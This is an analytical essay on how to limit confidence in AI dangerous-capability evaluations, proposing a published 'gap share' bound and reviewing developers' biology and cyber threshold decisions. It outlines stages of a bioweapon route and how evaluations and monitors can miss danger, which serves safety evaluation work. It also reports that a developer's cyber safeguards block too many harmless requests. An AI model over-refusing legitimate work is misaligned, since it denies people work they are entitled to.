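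Real use can help evaluators design better tests. OpenAI recommends that test tasks match those in deployment in kind and length, but outsiders seldom see the private data needed to check whether they do. One attempt at outside review began in November, when Transluce announced that some of its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). They are assessing how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and Transluce plans to publish its conclusions.

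Monitoring has more serious limits for dangerous capabilities. A developer cannot see private use of open-weight models. Even when it hosts the model, it can see somebody asking about a virus but not whether a laboratory experiment worked. And monitoring a released model can reveal a danger only after people have had a chance to exploit it. Monitoring internal use before release avoids this last problem, but a developer's staff are unlikely to use the model as a terrorist or criminal would.

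### Incidents

SecureBio ranks incidents highest because they involve real attackers and the whole route to harm. Even so, investigators may struggle to tell whether AI made the difference. SecureBio expects that the first people to carry out a biological attack with AI's help will have been almost capable of it without AI. Biological attacks are also hard to investigate in general. The inquiries into the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years.

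The breaches of 2026 have given evaluators real hacking incidents to study, but evaluators have to make decisions about biology without such evidence, because the first clear biological incident could kill a great many people.

A period without incidents is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a dangerous model would lead to an average of one serious attempt a year, and that the authorities or the developer would detect half of such attempts. There would then be a 78% chance of detecting nothing in the first six months. Someone who began with a 20% probability that the model was dangerous should lower it only to about 16% if nothing was detected in that time. Developers often release a more capable model within six months, and the older model's clean record is even weaker evidence about its successor.

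## How far a shared gap should limit confidence in a pass

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has run a new laboratory trial or an incident has exposed a danger. However many tests the model passes, the odds of danger fall by at most a factor of 1/g, where g is the gap share. A developer with a rough estimate of g can therefore account for what its tests can't detect by publishing this limit beside the scores.

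### The procedure

The calculation is easy, and most of the work comes before it:

1. State the claim: who might do the harm, what the harm is, how people get access to the model, and what alternative its help has to beat.
2. List the steps that lead to the harm.
3. Mark each step that at least one test reaches.
4. Keep the gaps that could hide a danger, and set aside those that can only exaggerate one.
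5. Estimate g for the remaining gaps, as a range with reasons.
6. Calculate the limit and publish it with the scores.

The wording of the claim can matter more than anything that follows. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could significantly help expert-backed teams with moderate resources to make novel weapons. Under the current version, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that in April 2026 Anthropic had accepted that many models already met the old wording, read literally. The same test results can therefore pass under one wording and fail under the other, and an estimate of g for one doesn't carry over to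 the other.

Anterola and colleagues compare the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and try to derive common minimum standards from them. For biological weapons, they divide the route to harm into six stages. The last column of the table below combines their assessment of existing tests with the tasks in ABC-Bench.

| Stage | Main barrier | What existing tests reach |
|---|---|---|
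| Ideation (choosing an agent and planning) | Information | Most of it, though models have saturated some of the tests |
| Acquisition | Materials and suppliers' checks | DNA design on a computer, but no real orders |
| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | Part of it, through troubleshooting questions such as VCT's |
| Formulation | Tacit knowledge | Very little |
| Delivery | Physical and operational obstacles | No dedicated test |
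| Evasion (of checks and investigators) | Institutions | Suppliers' checks only, on a computer |

Not every empty area in the table belongs in g. The lack of tests for formulation and delivery, like the lack of laboratory work in written tests, matters mainly for a model that does well on the early stages. The lack of defenders in cybersecurity tests is also left out of g.

Evaluators should decide g and which tests count towards the pass before they see the scores. Otherwise, a developer whose model outscores experts on the written tests could drop those tests from its argument and keep the same g, even though g should rise because the remaining tests would cover fewer dangers.

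### How large the limit is

The table shows the lowest probability of danger that any number of passes can leave, for three starting probabilities.

| Gap share (g) | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

Evaluators who start with a 20% probability of danger and want to claim that a pass lowers it to 1% or less need a g of about 4% or less, which means believing that their type of test could expose at least 24 of every 25 dangerous models. Evaluators who start at 5% can make the same claim with a g of up to 19%, but they then have to justify starting so low.

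Publishing the limit would also help readers judge close calls. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials with experts, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied protocol scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance. The samples were small, and neither figure came with a confidence interval. A reader who sees only 1.97 can't tell how likely the true ratio is to exceed 2, or how much of the danger the trial could have detected.

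### Asking experts

The quickest way to estimate g is to ask people who know the field to suppose that the model is dangerous, then say how likely it is that no test in the suite could show it. If they instead answer the more natural question of how likely the model is to be dangerous, the calculation will count the starting probability twice.

The probability of danger after a pass also depends on how evaluators combine the answers. Suppose that probability was 20% before testing, and nine members of a panel put g at 2% while the tenth puts it at 60%. A pass would lower the probability of danger to 0.5% if evaluators use the median g of 2%, or to 1.9% if they use the average of 7.8%. They should use the average if they have no reason to trust one member more than another. One dissenter can therefore raise the remaining probability almost fourfold, so it is worth finding out whether that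 person knows of a route to harm that the others missed.

Experts on cyberattacks can check their estimates against breach reports and databases of known software flaws. Biology has no such record, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare. Anterola and colleagues conclude that structured questioning of experts can sharpen estimates for each stage of the route to an attack but can't validate them. They want panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity researchers. No single published exercise in biology yet covers the whole route, gives a probability for each stage, starts from an explicit baseline and is accepted across companies.

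### Working through the steps

A step-by-step analysis breaks one vague question into several narrower ones. Evaluators might judge that if a model is dangerous, there is a 60% chance that its help would show up in planning, knowledge or design, a 25% chance that it would show up only in guiding somebody through laboratory work, and a 15% chance that it would show up only in later stages. A suite of written and computer-based tests would miss the last two, so its g is 40%. If the probability of danger was 20% before testing, it is still at least 9.1% after a pass. Adding a trial that can detect help with laboratory work lowers g to 15% and the minimum probability to 3.6%. These figures are invented, but this kind of analysis shows which new test would be worth paying for.

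If an attack needs every stage to succeed, one very hard stage protects against the whole attack, however much a model helps with the others. Anterola and colleagues accept this for some stages but argue that attackers can acquire materials, or deliver a weapon, by several interchangeable routes. Treating one of those routes as a bottleneck is a common mistake. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If a test shows that a model is no use on one route, and that route always fails, the chance is still 36%.

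The estimates for individual stages are still uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. For one kind of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues estimate the probability of completing every phase at 0.084. Varying their assumptions about just two phases gives estimates from about 0.05 to about 0.12. They also warn that biological design tools and laboratory automation are weakening the physical barriers, so an estimate of g needs revising with each generation of models. Any list of steps also leaves out routes that nobody has thought of.

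For biology, they conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible common threshold. They can only specify the evidence it would need, which is a measured or elicited increase in success at acquisition, formulation and delivery. For cyberattacks, they propose that developers add safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, within a budget of 100 million tokens. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. The rule can also miss capable models, because one that completes the range 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

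### Counting past passes

A developer's experience with its suite can rule out only high failure rates unless it covers many models. For example, 20 models might have passed with none later proving dangerous. If 14% of passing models were dangerous, a record like this would still occur about one time in 20, so it can't exclude a failure rate of 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 passes, with no model later proving dangerous.

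The failure rate here is the share of passing models that are dangerous, not the gap share, g. If a fifth of the models tested were dangerous, a failure rate of 14% would mean a gap share of about 65%. Twenty clean passes are therefore almost no evidence that g is below 4%.

Even the 14% holds only if somebody would have noticed every surprise. If people would have noticed only half of them, the possible failure rate doubles to 28%. The share noticed might be much lower for biological weapons, because few people try to make them and the safeguards on a released model may keep a dangerous capability from causing any harm that would reveal it.

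The passes are also not independent. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic judged at least six models to be below CB-2: Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Six independent passes would allow a failure rate as high as 39%. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes Opus 5's result as following from its similarity to Mythos, which hadn't crossed the threshold either. He thinks this makes sense, provided that Opus 5's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. However, it means a mistake about one model would carry over to the next. If the six passes amount to only two separate judgements, the failure rate could be as high as 78%. The wording of the threshold also changed during the year, so the passes don't all support the same claim.

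None of the three methods can currently show that g is as low as 4% for biology. The step-by-step analysis is the most useful because it gives outsiders something specific to dispute, and experts can supply its numbers. The record of passes is mainly useful as evidence against a low g, since a single confirmed surprise would show that the gap is real.

### What three developers concluded

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2. Doubt changed the conclusion about CB-1. In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's later admission that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, but the company has kept the stricter classification.

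On CB-2, the card's summary relies on observed weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several failings that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. These failings are better evidence than a clean result alone, because they are specific enough for other people to argue about whether a weapons project could succeed despite them. How much they matter depends on how the threshold is worded. A model with poor judgement can't replace a leading specialist, but it could still help a team of specialists who supply the judgement themselves. The summary doesn't give a probability for its conclusion. Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards as on its Fable models, which gives some protection if the pass is wrong.

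OpenAI acted on its doubt about GPT-6 Astra before it had reached a firm conclusion. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its Critical level. That level covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, and in September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't by itself show whether the doubt came from high scores or from gaps in the tests, which call for different remedies.

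The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more reassuring about Beam, the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. It rates Beam as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means that Beam adds no material danger compared with similar open models.

Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's written test about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the experts' 31%, so its knowledge offers little reassurance. Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert graded the plans, and nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3.

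The report states that the trial had no laboratory work, so it couldn't measure manual skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether any plan would succeed, and that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection still concludes from the trial that neither model gives novices material uplift. The design can't support this, because every participant had a model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. The sample is also very small: one of the ten people using Beam scored above zero, and at 95% confidence the true share could be as high as 45%.

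The missing laboratory work didn't make Reflection more cautious about its rating. In its final assessment, the company cites real-world barriers outside the model as reassurance, although its trial hadn't tested how well they hold. Its narrower claim, that Beam adds little to what other open models offer, is easier to defend. A shared gap weakens that claim only if the missing tests would have shown a difference between Beam and the other models. But if those models are dangerous, Beam could be just as dangerous and still be rated "Limited". Its release also gives the next developer one more open model to compare its own with.

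Reflection's cyber assessment has two limitations that could skew its results in opposite directions. Beam attempted 50 capture-the-flag challenges with a harness that Reflection hadn't tuned for hacking, which could understate its ability, and faced no active defenders, which could overstate it. Reflection acknowledges both limitations and judges that neither overturns its conclusion. That is reasonable for the missing defenders but less so for the harness. Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most other models solved all or nearly all of them, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. Beam may therefore have failed easy challenges for reasons other than a lack of skill. Running the same challenges on a second harness would have been an easy way to check.

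### Objections to setting a limit

Any figure for g is a guess, but leaving g out amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is a much less plausible guess. Evaluators often don't need a precise value. To reject a claim that a pass lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 1%, they only have to show that g is probably well above 4%. A figure such as 5.9% is harder to defend, because its decimal place suggests an accuracy that nobody has. A developer could instead report that, if g is between 0.1 and 0.5, a pass can reduce the odds of danger by a factor of at most two to ten. Readers could then apply that range to their own starting probability.

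A more practical worry is that developers would choose a convenient g. This is harder if they publish their steps and reasons, and harder still if they also ask outsiders for their own estimates. Developers can already be optimistic in private, and other people can at least correct a published estimate.

A pass can still be useful despite this limit. With a g of 0.25, it lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 5.9%, which could change how much testing to do next or how many people should get access. A suite can also support high confidence in a narrow claim, such as that a model cannot solve a certain class of hacking exercise alone, if its tests reach everything the claim covers.

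The same reasoning limits confidence in an alarm. Suppose that a quarter of harmless models would set off every test in a suite because the tasks are tidy or the targets have no defenders. Even if every dangerous model did so too, an alarm on every test would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to at most 50%, however many tests there were. For instance, Beam's high score on the pathogen questions is weak evidence that it would enable a novice to make a weapon.

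But a mistaken pass may go uncorrected for longer than a mistaken alarm, because a pass usually ends the inquiry. An alarm gives a developer good reason to run the expensive trial that would settle the matter, and to add safeguards in the meantime.

### What precaution costs

If the limit is too high for the claim a developer wants to make, the developer can add a different type of test, restrict access or treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did the last of these with GPT-5 in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI treated the model as High for biology although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that level.

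Whether stricter safeguards are worthwhile after a pass depends on their cost and the harm they would prevent, as well as the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and stricter safeguards would prevent all of it at a cost equivalent to 30 units. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 3%. Let g be the probability that a shared gap would hide a dangerous capability from every test in the suite. If the probability of danger was 20% before testing, it stays above 3% after a pass on even an unlimited number of tests, provided g is above about 12%. A developer confident that g is between 20% and 50% can therefore choose the stricter safeguards without a more precise estimate.

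Safeguards hinder legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Organisations whose biological research triggers the safeguards must apply for access through a verification programme. Anthropic accepts that its cyber safeguards block too many harmless requests, and says the wider margin on Opus 5.5 is temporary while it improves them.

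Developers can relax a precaution when it proves too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the company was right to make the change, most of the earlier blocks had hindered biologists without much benefit. Inconsistent precautions are harder to defend. For example, thezvi asks why Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5, which did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology.

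Restricting access is an alternative to blocking requests, but the restrictions may have to be very strict. For a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues calculate that controlled access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the expected additional harm below $1 billion a year. They call the figure illustrative. It rests on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and their range for those losses would put the target between about 0.7% and 7%.

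These precautions work only while the developer controls the model. Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train that behaviour away, and Reflection can't recall the copies. The developer of an open model has to allow for the gap before release, because it can't add effective restrictions afterwards.
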